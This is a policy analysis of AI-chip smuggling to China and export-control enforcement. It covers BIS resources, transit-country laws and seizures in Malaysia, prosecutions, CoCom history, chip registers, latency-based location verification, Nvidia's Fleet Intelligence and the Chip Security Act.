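A flag is useful only if someone independently checks the buyer's answer. At Super Micro, false records allegedly satisfied the people who had to approve the large orders.

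### What BIS can check for itself

BIS had a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. That was 23 percent more than the year before but well below the $303 million the administration had wanted. For fiscal 2027, BIS asked Congress for $450 million, partly to pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 export control officers abroad.

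The money covers licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, put his part of the budget at $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Jack Burnham, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, put federal spending on policing export controls in 2025 at $122 million in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), though he may have been counting more kinds of work. Both figures cover the policing of every controlled American product, and both are less than a quarter of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case, which was $510 million.

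Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters's figures support this so far, since enforcement brought in $192 million in penalties in fiscal 2025. But about half of that probably came from one settlement, in which a maker of chip-design software paid a $95 million administrative penalty. Large companies can pay such fines, but a shell company usually has no assets left to collect. An agency that relied on fines for its funding would therefore have a reason to neglect smugglers who use shell companies.

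BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). These officers carry out end-use checks, with help from embassy staff and agents who travel from the United States. In the years before 2025, BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, covering every kind of controlled good in dozens of countries. Visiting all 585 buyers flagged in the earlier example would use about half of that capacity on chips, but visiting the 76 would be manageable.

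The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) described end-use checks as a critical part of the bureau's work. These checks are good at exposing buyers who have made little effort to look legitimate. ALX, for instance, failed one in Singapore. A visitor can quickly find out that an address is an empty office or that a supposed data centre has no power supply.

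A well-funded smuggler can prepare for an inspection, and the company being inspected often knows when it will happen. An officer who walks through a warehouse reading labels learns only that some boxes with the right labels were there that day, which is why the dummy servers in the Super Micro case could allegedly pass for real ones.

Officers could make staging harder by choosing machines themselves, having someone switch them on and comparing the serial numbers stored in the hardware with the manufacturer's records. This takes longer and requires technical staff. It also does not work on servers in sealed boxes, so a buyer could avoid the check by claiming that the data centre is not ready yet. Even a successful check shows only where a machine is on that day, and the company could ship it elsewhere the following week.

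### Who gains from a doubtful sale

The companies best placed to notice a bad order also earn money by accepting it. European firms competed for Khan's business in the 1970s, and Leybold sold to several weapons programmes until the publicity became too damaging. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, according to Hendrix's transcript. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman. McGuire concluded that it is risky to leave enforcement of export controls to private companies.

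Fines are supposed to change a seller's calculation, and the maximum administrative fine is the greater of about $374,000 and twice the value of the sale. Suppose a seller keeps a share g of the price as profit and has a chance q of paying the maximum fine on a large sale. It loses money on average if 2q is greater than g. A reseller with a 10 percent margin should therefore refuse the sale if the chance of the fine is above 5 percent, while the threshold for a chip designer with a 70 percent margin is 35 percent.

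The calculation leaves out prison, bad publicity and the loss of export rights, all of which make a bad sale less attractive. It also assumes that a refused sale is a lost sale. When chips are scarce, a seller can turn away a doubtful buyer and offer the same servers to another waiting customer. Nvidia and the server makers may therefore lose less by refusing than Leybold did, at least until supply catches up with demand. A small reseller with one big customer can't count on replacing the sale, and neither can a salesman whose pay depends on closing it.

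Leybold countered the salesman's incentive to make the sale by giving another office the power to stop a shipment. Such controls work better against careless employees than against dishonest senior ones, like those who allegedly deceived Super Micro's compliance team.

Companies also tend to become less vigilant once a scandal fades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Preventing Illegal Exports* found that corporate vigilance was often short-lived and that Western governments closed specific loopholes only after major scandals. Chip smuggling is now causing such a scandal, and the US government has responded mainly with penalties. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) noted that government training and outreach for exporters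 had slowed as penalties rose, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that the Commerce Department was engaging less with industry.

Higher penalties give sellers more reason to investigate buyers, but do not make those buyers easier to identify. Leybold's managers wanted the names of front companies in 1993, and server makers need them now. BIS can publish such names on the Entity List, but it was slow to add Megaspeed.

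## Seizures, prosecutions and the countries in between

Once a false buyer has deceived a seller and the goods have shipped, authorities along the route need the legal power to inspect them. Governments created several such powers in the years around the seizure of the BBC China, all of them for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These powers mostly don't cover chips, so stopping a chip shipment depends on the ordinary trade law of the countries it passes through.

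### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the So San, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States soon released the cargo because no law prohibited Yemen from buying missiles from North Korea.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May, with ten other countries. Its members endorse principles that the founders agreed on in September 2003. They promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and "related materials" to and from states and groups "of proliferation concern", to share intelligence quickly and to strengthen their own laws. They also promise to search suspicious ships in their ports or under their flag, to seriously consider letting other members board those ships, and to make suspicious aircraft in their airspace land for inspection.

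All these promises apply only as far as national and international law allow. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget, and it gives navies no new right to board ships. On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. A warship may board a foreign ship suspected of piracy or slave trading, for instance, but not one suspected of carrying centrifuge parts.

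The United States partly filled this gap by signing ship-boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Liberia and Panama, where a large share of the world's merchant ships are registered. The US Navy still has to ask permission, but under the Liberian agreement it may board a ship if it gets no answer within two hours.

More than 100 countries have endorsed the initiative, but China, India, Pakistan and South Africa have not. Of the five countries that the newest chip rule singles out, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are members, while Indonesia and Brazil are not.

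Membership does little to stop chips, because the boarding agreements define the related materials they cover as goods destined for use in weapons of mass destruction. A shipment of chips to a nuclear weapons laboratory might qualify. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, cites a report that the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, acquired Nvidia chips. But the customers in the smuggling cases are mostly unnamed companies. Panama's agreement would give it no basis for letting Americans search a container ship for servers that will run a chatbot.

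Chips also often travel by air. A server with eight GPUs weighs about 130 kilograms, so 30 of them weigh roughly four tonnes, an ordinary load for a cargo plane. The BBC China's voyage gave officials time to follow the cargo and arrange an unscheduled stop, but a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong takes about four hours. If customs officers don't find the servers before take-off, they probably won't recover them.

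### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every member state. States must forbid private groups and individuals to make, acquire, possess or transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also secure related goods, police borders, regulate the goods' export and transit, check end users and punish offenders. A committee reviews what states have done and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot penalise a government that does nothing.

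Security Council Resolution 1540 covers goods that appear on international or national control lists and could help someone make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AI chips are on the US control list, and computers can simulate weapons, so a lawyer could argue that the resolution covers them, but no other government has to agree. The Security Council could settle the question with a new resolution, but China has a veto and would be very unlikely to vote for controls aimed at itself. Even in 2004, the sponsors had to remove a reference to interdiction to get China's vote.

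The buyer's legal position is also different. Libya's secret programme violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from December 2006 anyone who sold Iran centrifuge parts defied the Security Council. A Chinese company that installs a smuggled server breaks no Chinese law, and China breaks no treaty by allowing this. The company may have broken American law if it helped arrange the export, but China does not extradite its citizens. Sellers can therefore advertise restricted chips on Chinese websites, which nobody could do with centrifuge rotors.

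Resolution 1540 has helped indirectly against chip smuggling, because it pushed governments to pass trade laws that they could later apply to other goods.

### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysian police found in 2004 that SCOPE, the factory that made Khan's centrifuge parts, had broken no Malaysian law. Parliament's lower house did not pass a bill to fill this gap, the Strategic Trade Bill, until April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak attended a nuclear security summit in Washington.

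Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act requires a permit to export listed goods or move them through the country. Its list follows those of the international supplier groups, which do not include AI chips as such. Under the Act's "catch-all" clause, anyone who knows or suspects that unlisted goods will be put to a forbidden use must tell the government at least 30 days before the goods leave.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry used this clause to require a permit for the export, trans-shipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. This made the law, which Malaysia had passed because of centrifuges, its main tool against chip smugglers. The ministry said the requirement would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

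Parliament wrote the catch-all clause with weapons of mass destruction in mind, so a defendant might argue that it does not cover a server being shipped to an internet company. Adding the chips to the list would remove that argument.

The permit rule also came too late for much of the alleged trade. Prosecutors say that Greg Lui's Californian company, Earthmade, sent servers through Malaysia in 2023 and 2024, before Malaysia required a specific permit for them. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), Malaysian police began investigating American allegations under the 2010 Act three months before the permit rule. The trade ministry leads the inquiry, which also involves the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs. After 19 months, the home minister called the inquiry very complex and announced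 no charges.

### Two cargoes at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs announced two large seizures in 2026. In the first, in June, officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about US$13 million. The shipment was declared as "computer components" and bound for elsewhere in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reported that the servers had passed through the airport's Free Commercial Zone without the necessary permits.

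Officers found the second cargo, 30 servers, on 15 October, also in the airport's free zone. It was in transit between two other Asian countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. A law that covered exports of Malaysian goods but not transit would not have applied to it. The servers were worth about $400,000 each, more than twice as much as those in June, which suggests newer chips.

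Free zones attract smugglers, Khan's network among them, for the same reason they attract honest traders: goods can pass through them with few formalities.

Customs officers suspect that a syndicate is using the airport, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). Tom's Hardware put the seizures linked to the syndicate at $25 million, the combined value of the two cargoes. If one group lost both, it kept using the same airport for months after the first loss. Smugglers whose profits can cover a lost cargo might plausibly do this, but it would also have given customs officers a pattern to look for.

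The permit rule makes these cases much easier to bring. As Popular AI explained, officials have alleged a false declaration and a missing permit. They can prove both from documents in Malaysia without establishing who would have received the servers. Singapore's investigators in the Megaspeed case, by contrast, had to depend on foreign records.

But a case about a missing permit may also go no further than seizing the cargo. The Malaysian seizures will do as much damage as the seizure of the BBC China's cargo only if investigators can trace the payments and documents back to the organisers. Including the June cargo, the seizures that governments have valued total about $75 million, or roughly half a percent of the trade's value implied by Epoch AI's median estimate.

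### Why transit countries enforce their own law

A Singaporean court cannot convict anyone of breaking American export rules. A foreign control applies in Singapore only if the government writes it into local law. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act draws on the control lists of the international supplier groups, so it does not automatically cover goods that only the United States controls.

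The natural international list for AI chips would be the one kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Each member can decide whether to allow a sale, and Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the list. China is not a member. The United States therefore has to persuade each transit country separately.

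Singapore charges people with lying to their suppliers, which requires no new rule but covers only shipments that involve a lie. Malaysia requires a permit for every shipment of the chips, whether or not anyone lied. Its government can also tell Malaysians that it is enforcing a Malaysian law, although the rule names only American chips. Malaysian officials decide on each permit and could approve a shipment that Washington would have refused.

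Both countries depend on trade and have reason not to slow it down. China is the largest trading partner of each. Opening more boxes at an airport delays legitimate cargo. Stricter searches for chips mainly benefit the United States, and neither country suffers directly if a server reaches Shanghai.

But both also want American chips for their own data centres. Ten days before Malaysia introduced its permit rule, news broke that the Trump administration was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to avoid them. In October 2025 it also promised in a trade agreement with the United States to align with American export controls, which Malaysian critics attacked as a loss of independence.

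Despite these efforts, Malaysia is one of the five countries listed in the American rule of November 2026. The licence requirement gives Malaysia a reason to cooperate, since its data centres now depend on American approvals. But other governments may conclude that cooperation earns them little. Singapore has a similar complaint about the help it got with Megaspeed. A transit country is more likely to spend police time on an American problem if it gets evidence and faster licences in return.

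### How much prosecution deters

In November 2026 the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department announced that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants since President Trump returned to office, in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars. They also reported that financial penalties in export cases for all controlled goods, not only chips, had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden years. The announcement did not include any convictions or prison terms.

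The maximum penalties are high. In the Janford case in Florida, the US Department of Justice listed 20 years for each export-control violation, 10 for each smuggling count and 20 for each money laundering count. Judges rarely impose sentences close to those totals. Federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory, start at 63 to 78 months for a first offender who evaded national security or weapons-related controls, and at 15 to 21 months for other export offences. Lawyers may well argue about which range applies to a chip that companies mostly use for commercial software.

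Past cases give a better idea of what smugglers can expect.

| Defendant | Goods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Benlin Yuan | AI chips | Faces up to 20 years and a $1 million fine if convicted |
| Fanyue Gong | AI chips | Faces up to 10 years if convicted |
| Alan Hao Hsu | AI chips | Pleaded guilty; maximum 10 years |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | AI servers | Pleaded guilty; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
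| A Californian electrical engineer | Chips with military uses, for China | 63 months |
| Qiang Hu | Pressure transducers | 34 months |
| Sihai Cheng | Pressure transducers for Iran | Nine years |
| Gotthard Lerch | Pipe system for Libya | Five and a half years, of which he served about two |

The US Department of Justice gave the penalties for Yuan and Gong when it announced their arrests. The department's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison* describes the engineer's case, which is older and did not involve AI chips. That case is still a closer guide to AI chip smuggling than the nuclear cases are, because it involved semiconductors bound for China.

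Cheng's nine-year sentence is unusual, and the judge tied it to nuclear weapons. A prosecutor will find it harder to connect a server to a particular harm, especially now that the government has begun to license H200 sales to China. A defendant might point out at sentencing that customers there can now buy the same model legally. But chip cases involve far more money than most nuclear ones, and the smugglers seem to be motivated by profit, so the prospect of a few years in prison could strongly deter them.

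Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. The American record on this is mixed. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five of the cases and found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Charges also often come late. Lui was arrested about two years after the last shipments in his case, and by then the buyers had probably used the servers for most of the time the hardware was competitive.

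American prosecutors can also reach some members of a network much more easily than others. Most of the known defendants bought or shipped the goods from inside the United States. Steven Chang, the former head of Super Micro's Taiwan office, is in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Customers in China are even harder to reach. Investigators used undercover sales to catch some of Iran's buyers when they travelled, but a Chinese company can send a broker instead.

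Deterrence should therefore work best on executives, salesmen, bankers, freight managers and others with careers and property in countries that cooperate. The largest alleged schemes relied on such people. A broker with few assets who can work from Shenzhen has much less to fear.

Prosecutions also help, even if they deter no one, by showing inspectors how smugglers work. According to the US Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China* (2026), Lui's indictment, like the one in the Super Micro case, describes dummy servers set up to fool inspectors. After two such cases, inspectors should know not to accept a row of labelled boxes as proof that the real servers are there.

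### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Western technology embargo on the Soviet bloc may be a better comparison for the volume of the chip trade. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It eventually had 17 members, who met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without permission. Besides military technology, the lists covered computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, many of which had ordinary commercial buyers. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members dissolved it in 1994.

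Lind and Mastanduno find that the Soviet Union got much of what it wanted anyway. In 1963 the KGB set up a department to acquire Western equipment. By the early 1980s about 1,000 officers worked on this worldwide, some 60 of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. They placed agents in companies, bribed customs officials and created front companies. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director estimated that Soviet intelligence had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, some of it openly. The Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

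CoCom's members also weakened it. They could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, they did so thousands of times a year. The United States itself allowed the sale of precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviets advanced milling machines. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which American analysts noticed in 1987. Toshiba Machine had refused the business until it learned that French firms were selling similar machines. France later excused its sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". The Nuclear Suppliers Group's refusal notices are meant to prevent this kind of undercutting.

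American attempts to coerce allies also backfired. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts anyway, and the United States backed down in 1982.

Lind and Mastanduno expect the controls on China to fare worse. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Soviet Union often failed to make good use of the technology it obtained, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to innovate, but Chinese companies do not have this difficulty.

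The comparison has limits because CoCom depended on allied companies that made competing products. If one country refused a sale, another could make it. No French or Japanese company can now offer China a substitute for Nvidia's best chips, and American law applies to those chips even when they are abroad. But an allied transit country could still undermine the controls without selling China anything, by declining to inspect its free zones.

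The Soviet Union also mostly wanted designs and production equipment. One milling machine could shape propellers for years, and one stolen blueprint could serve a whole industry if its engineers could reproduce the design. Chinese AI companies want chips to use, need hundreds of thousands of them and have to replace them as better ones appear. The KGB's success in obtaining samples is weak evidence that smugglers can keep up deliveries on that scale, although Epoch AI's estimates suggest that so far they have.

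Lind and Mastanduno also predict that controls that start out narrow will keep growing, as CoCom's did. The chip rules have grown several times since 2022, but the US government has also loosened them by abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule and opening a legal channel for the H200. Lind and Mastanduno treat the temptation to trade controls away in negotiations as a separate weakness. They cite the sale of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip, which Trump first blocked and then allowed in 2025, reportedly in exchange for Chinese minerals.

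Their evidence that China has adapted is open to dispute. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose R1 model rivalled American ones in January 2025, as a sign that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation. Yet its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Even if scarcity pushed DeepSeek to find ways to manage with fewer chips, it could still have done better with more.

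CoCom also had some effect despite its leaks. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls likely mattered but think the Soviet economy's own failings mattered more. Scholars trying to explain Iran's slow progress with centrifuges have the same difficulty separating the effect of controls from domestic failings. Chinese companies are much better than the Soviets were at using what they get, so each smuggled chip should reduce the American lead more than a computer smuggled to the Soviet Union did.

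## Counting and locating every chip

Customs officers and prosecutors usually start work after goods have been diverted. Nuclear inspectors spend most of their time accounting for material that is still in place, so that a theft or secret transfer leaves a gap in the books. The IAEA accounts for enough material to make more than 200,000 bombs, with about 3,000 inspection visits a year. If governments could account for AI chips in a similar way, the size of the market would be much less of an obstacle.

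### How nuclear accounts work

Material accountancy begins with a declaration. A state that accepts full inspections tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and each plant records every receipt, shipment and loss. About once a year the plant measures everything it holds. Inspectors then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The gap between recorded and measured material should be zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, but it almost never is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors then have to judge whether honest error could explain the gap. In January 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had 206 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for after 25 years of operation, enough for about 25 bombs. Japan later recalculated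 the gap as 59 kilograms, and nobody found evidence of theft.

Inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. If a seal is intact, they don't need to reopen a container they have already checked. They choose other items to check at random. Some inspections are scheduled, and others come with little warning. At some centrifuge plants, the operator must let inspectors into the machine halls within two hours of a request, which leaves too little time to rearrange the pipes.

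This system would not have caught A.Q. Khan, who sold machine parts and designs outside any declared stock. It works only in states that let inspectors in, and it covers only what those states declare. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared reactors and found the accounts in order.

Inspectors once kept count of Iran's centrifuge parts. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran declared its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, and the IAEA monitored the workshops that made them. Iran began withholding recordings from the IAEA's cameras in 2021 and had the cameras removed in 2022. The IAEA then said it had lost track of how many parts Iran had and could not fully reconstruct the missing record.

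### What a register of chips would need

AI chips are easier to count than plutonium, some of which sticks to pipes during processing. Each chip has a serial number, so inspectors can identify which chips are missing and the last known owner of each.

The list could also start out nearly complete, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips and could record each one at the factory. Nuclear inspectors starting work in a new country depend instead on that country's own first declaration. Nvidia's register would still miss any chips that TSMC made for a different designer under a false name. According to McGuire, the November 2026 export rule restored restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips this way from TSMC and Samsung.

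Keeping the list accurate after the first sale would be harder. Every seller would have to report the next owner, even in sales within the United States, where a buyer can now resell chips without an export licence. Under that rule, Lenovo would have registered Alan Hao Hsu's company as the holder of the chips it bought, and Hsu would have had to show where they were or name the next holder. He could have lied again, but inspectors would have had an address to visit. Governments would also have to decide what to do about the millions of chips already sold.

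Inspectors would need access to data centres in other countries. BIS could make access a condition of the licences that exporters now need for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries in the November 2026 rule. The host government would still have to agree to visits by American officers.

Finally, inspectors would need proof that a chip is genuine. The Super Micro defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, but moving a number stored inside the chip is much harder. Since the H100, Nvidia has built a secret cryptographic key into each of its data-centre GPUs. An inspector can send the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a signature that only that key could have produced. A dummy server would fail this test. The test works only when the server is on, so inspectors would need the right to unpack boxes and connect the servers.

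### How many chips to check

Suppose a share f of the chips on a list is missing and an inspector checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 100 chips are missing from a stock of 10,000, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. The chance is about the same if 1,000 are missing from a stock of 100,000, because it depends mainly on the share of chips missing. For the same reason, pollsters use samples of similar size for Denmark and the United States.

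| Share of chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 37% | Nearly 100% | 7 |

The last row is the share of Megaspeed's GPUs that Nvidia's 2025 audit reportedly failed to find. Seven random checks against a full list would probably have exposed a gap of that size. Nvidia later said the GPUs were in other warehouses. That would have been a weaker defence if a register had recorded an address for each chip, because keeping a chip in an undeclared warehouse would itself have been a breach.

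Smugglers usually take whole servers, so inspectors should spread their sample across many servers instead of checking every chip in a few. A stock of 10,000 chips fills 1,250 servers with eight chips each. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks every chip in 38 servers, about 300 chips, has only about a 32 percent chance of noticing. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector has to visit about 265 servers but needs to check only one chip in each.

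The number of sites also affects how many checks inspectors need. If 100 data centres hold 1,000 chips each, 300 checks spread across all of them will probably reveal that 1 percent of the total is missing, but probably not that one data centre has lost ten chips. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a 1 percent loss at each site, inspectors would need about 260 checks per site, or 26,000 altogether.

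Officials who mainly want to limit China's total computing power can accept the smaller sample. Nuclear inspectors have less freedom to keep the sample small as the stock grows, because a bomb takes the same amount of plutonium however large the stock is. If 100 missing items are too many in a stock of 10,000, they are also too many in a stock of 100,000, where detecting the loss takes about 3,000 checks instead of 300.

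The calculation assumes that the list is complete and that nobody has prepared the site. A company that chooses which machines to show, or has a week to borrow servers from another site, can pass any number of checks. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once so that operators cannot lend each other fuel. Data centre inspectors would likewise have to visit several of a company's data centres at once, and choose which serial numbers to check only after they arrive.

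### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification can test a chip without a visit. A trusted server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. Therefore

greatest possible distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

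A reply that takes 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and the network equipment and signing take time. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, and no owner can make the signal travel faster than fibre allows. A chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, over fibre.

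This is precise enough for much of Southeast Asia. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip that responds to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds is not in China. Bangkok is only about 850 km from the Chinese border, so the limit there would have to be about 8 milliseconds. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so the limit there would be under 2 milliseconds, and a chip that really is in Taiwan might fail the test on an ordinary network.

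A busy network can also delay honest replies. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but a data centre with a poor connection may still look too far away. More landmarks would help, but their operators would have to protect them, because anyone who controlled one could report false times.

Someone trying to cheat could also put a computer near the landmark to answer on behalf of a chip in China. If the secret key is still inside the chip, this computer has to forward the question to China and wait for the answer, and the delay reveals the cheating. If someone has extracted the key, the computer can answer immediately. The method is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the key and of the software that uses it. A radio link is another possible weakness, because signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so a cautious tester would allow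 150 km per millisecond instead of 100.

Even a perfect location test shows only where a chip is, not who uses it. A GPU in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company passes every time, so controls on rented computing need other evidence. The test also can't locate a chip that never replies, and the buyer of a smuggled server has a strong incentive to keep it off the landmark's network.

Missing reports can still help investigators find smuggled chips. Suppose a million registered chips should report every week, smugglers have taken 3 percent of them, and 2 percent of the rest are broken, switched off or disconnected for security. About 30,000 smuggled chips and 19,400 others would then be silent, so roughly six in ten silent chips would be smuggled. Looking for customers with many silent chips would narrow the search further, because 500 of one customer's chips rarely break at once. Investigators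 could start asking questions within weeks, whereas in the Earthmade case agents arrested Greg Lui about two years after the last alleged shipments.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to show BIS auditors which GPUs they have and where. It estimates location from data the servers report about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

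On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that, like Megaspeed, mainly rent out GPUs. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has leverage because it can withhold official partner status, which cloud companies in Southeast Asia can reportedly get only by joining the monitoring programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed obtained a similar status in 2023, four days after changing owners.

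Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is fewer than Megaspeed reportedly bought, and a small part of the millions in use. The new requirement will raise the number but does not cover some routes that smugglers have used. Hsu's company and Janford Realtor, for example, were American buyers, and neither claimed to be a foreign cloud company. A reseller could also buy servers and never install the software. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. It will need to, because a customer with 1,000 GPUs could run the tool on only 900, and no one would know about the other 100 without comparing the result with sales records.

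### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal duty. The same month, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025) described the bill as asking Nvidia to prove that. The original text, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), also offered exporters an incentive, suggesting that better checks could lead to looser controls and to larger, faster shipments for partner countries.

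The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would decide what counts as one. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. It expected the bill to cost the government about $12 million in its first years, and to cost companies less than the roughly $200 million a year that triggers a special warning to Congress.

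Those options differ greatly in strength. An attestation is a signed statement, and most of the known schemes began with false statements. A location test is much harder to fake. The bill requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are already feasible, so a cautious Commerce Department could choose a weak option and still comply.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the committee's version with the original bill and finds that the committee also gave the department more time.

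| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of the stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require them, up to two years after the assessment |

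If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not be required until late 2030. These are the latest permitted dates, so Commerce could move faster.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects to the word "periodic". The bill's options include "periodic on-site audits or inventories", which does not require inspectors to arrive at random or at short notice. A draft of the bill published by the House Rules Committee also lists periodic audits first. The wording allows surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its own rules. But a company that knows the date of an audit can stage it, which makes the sampling calculation invalid. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly passed two planned inspections.

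Another weakness is that the bill would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. Without that record, inspectors have no complete list from which to draw a random sample. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

The chip industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in private talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said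 they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

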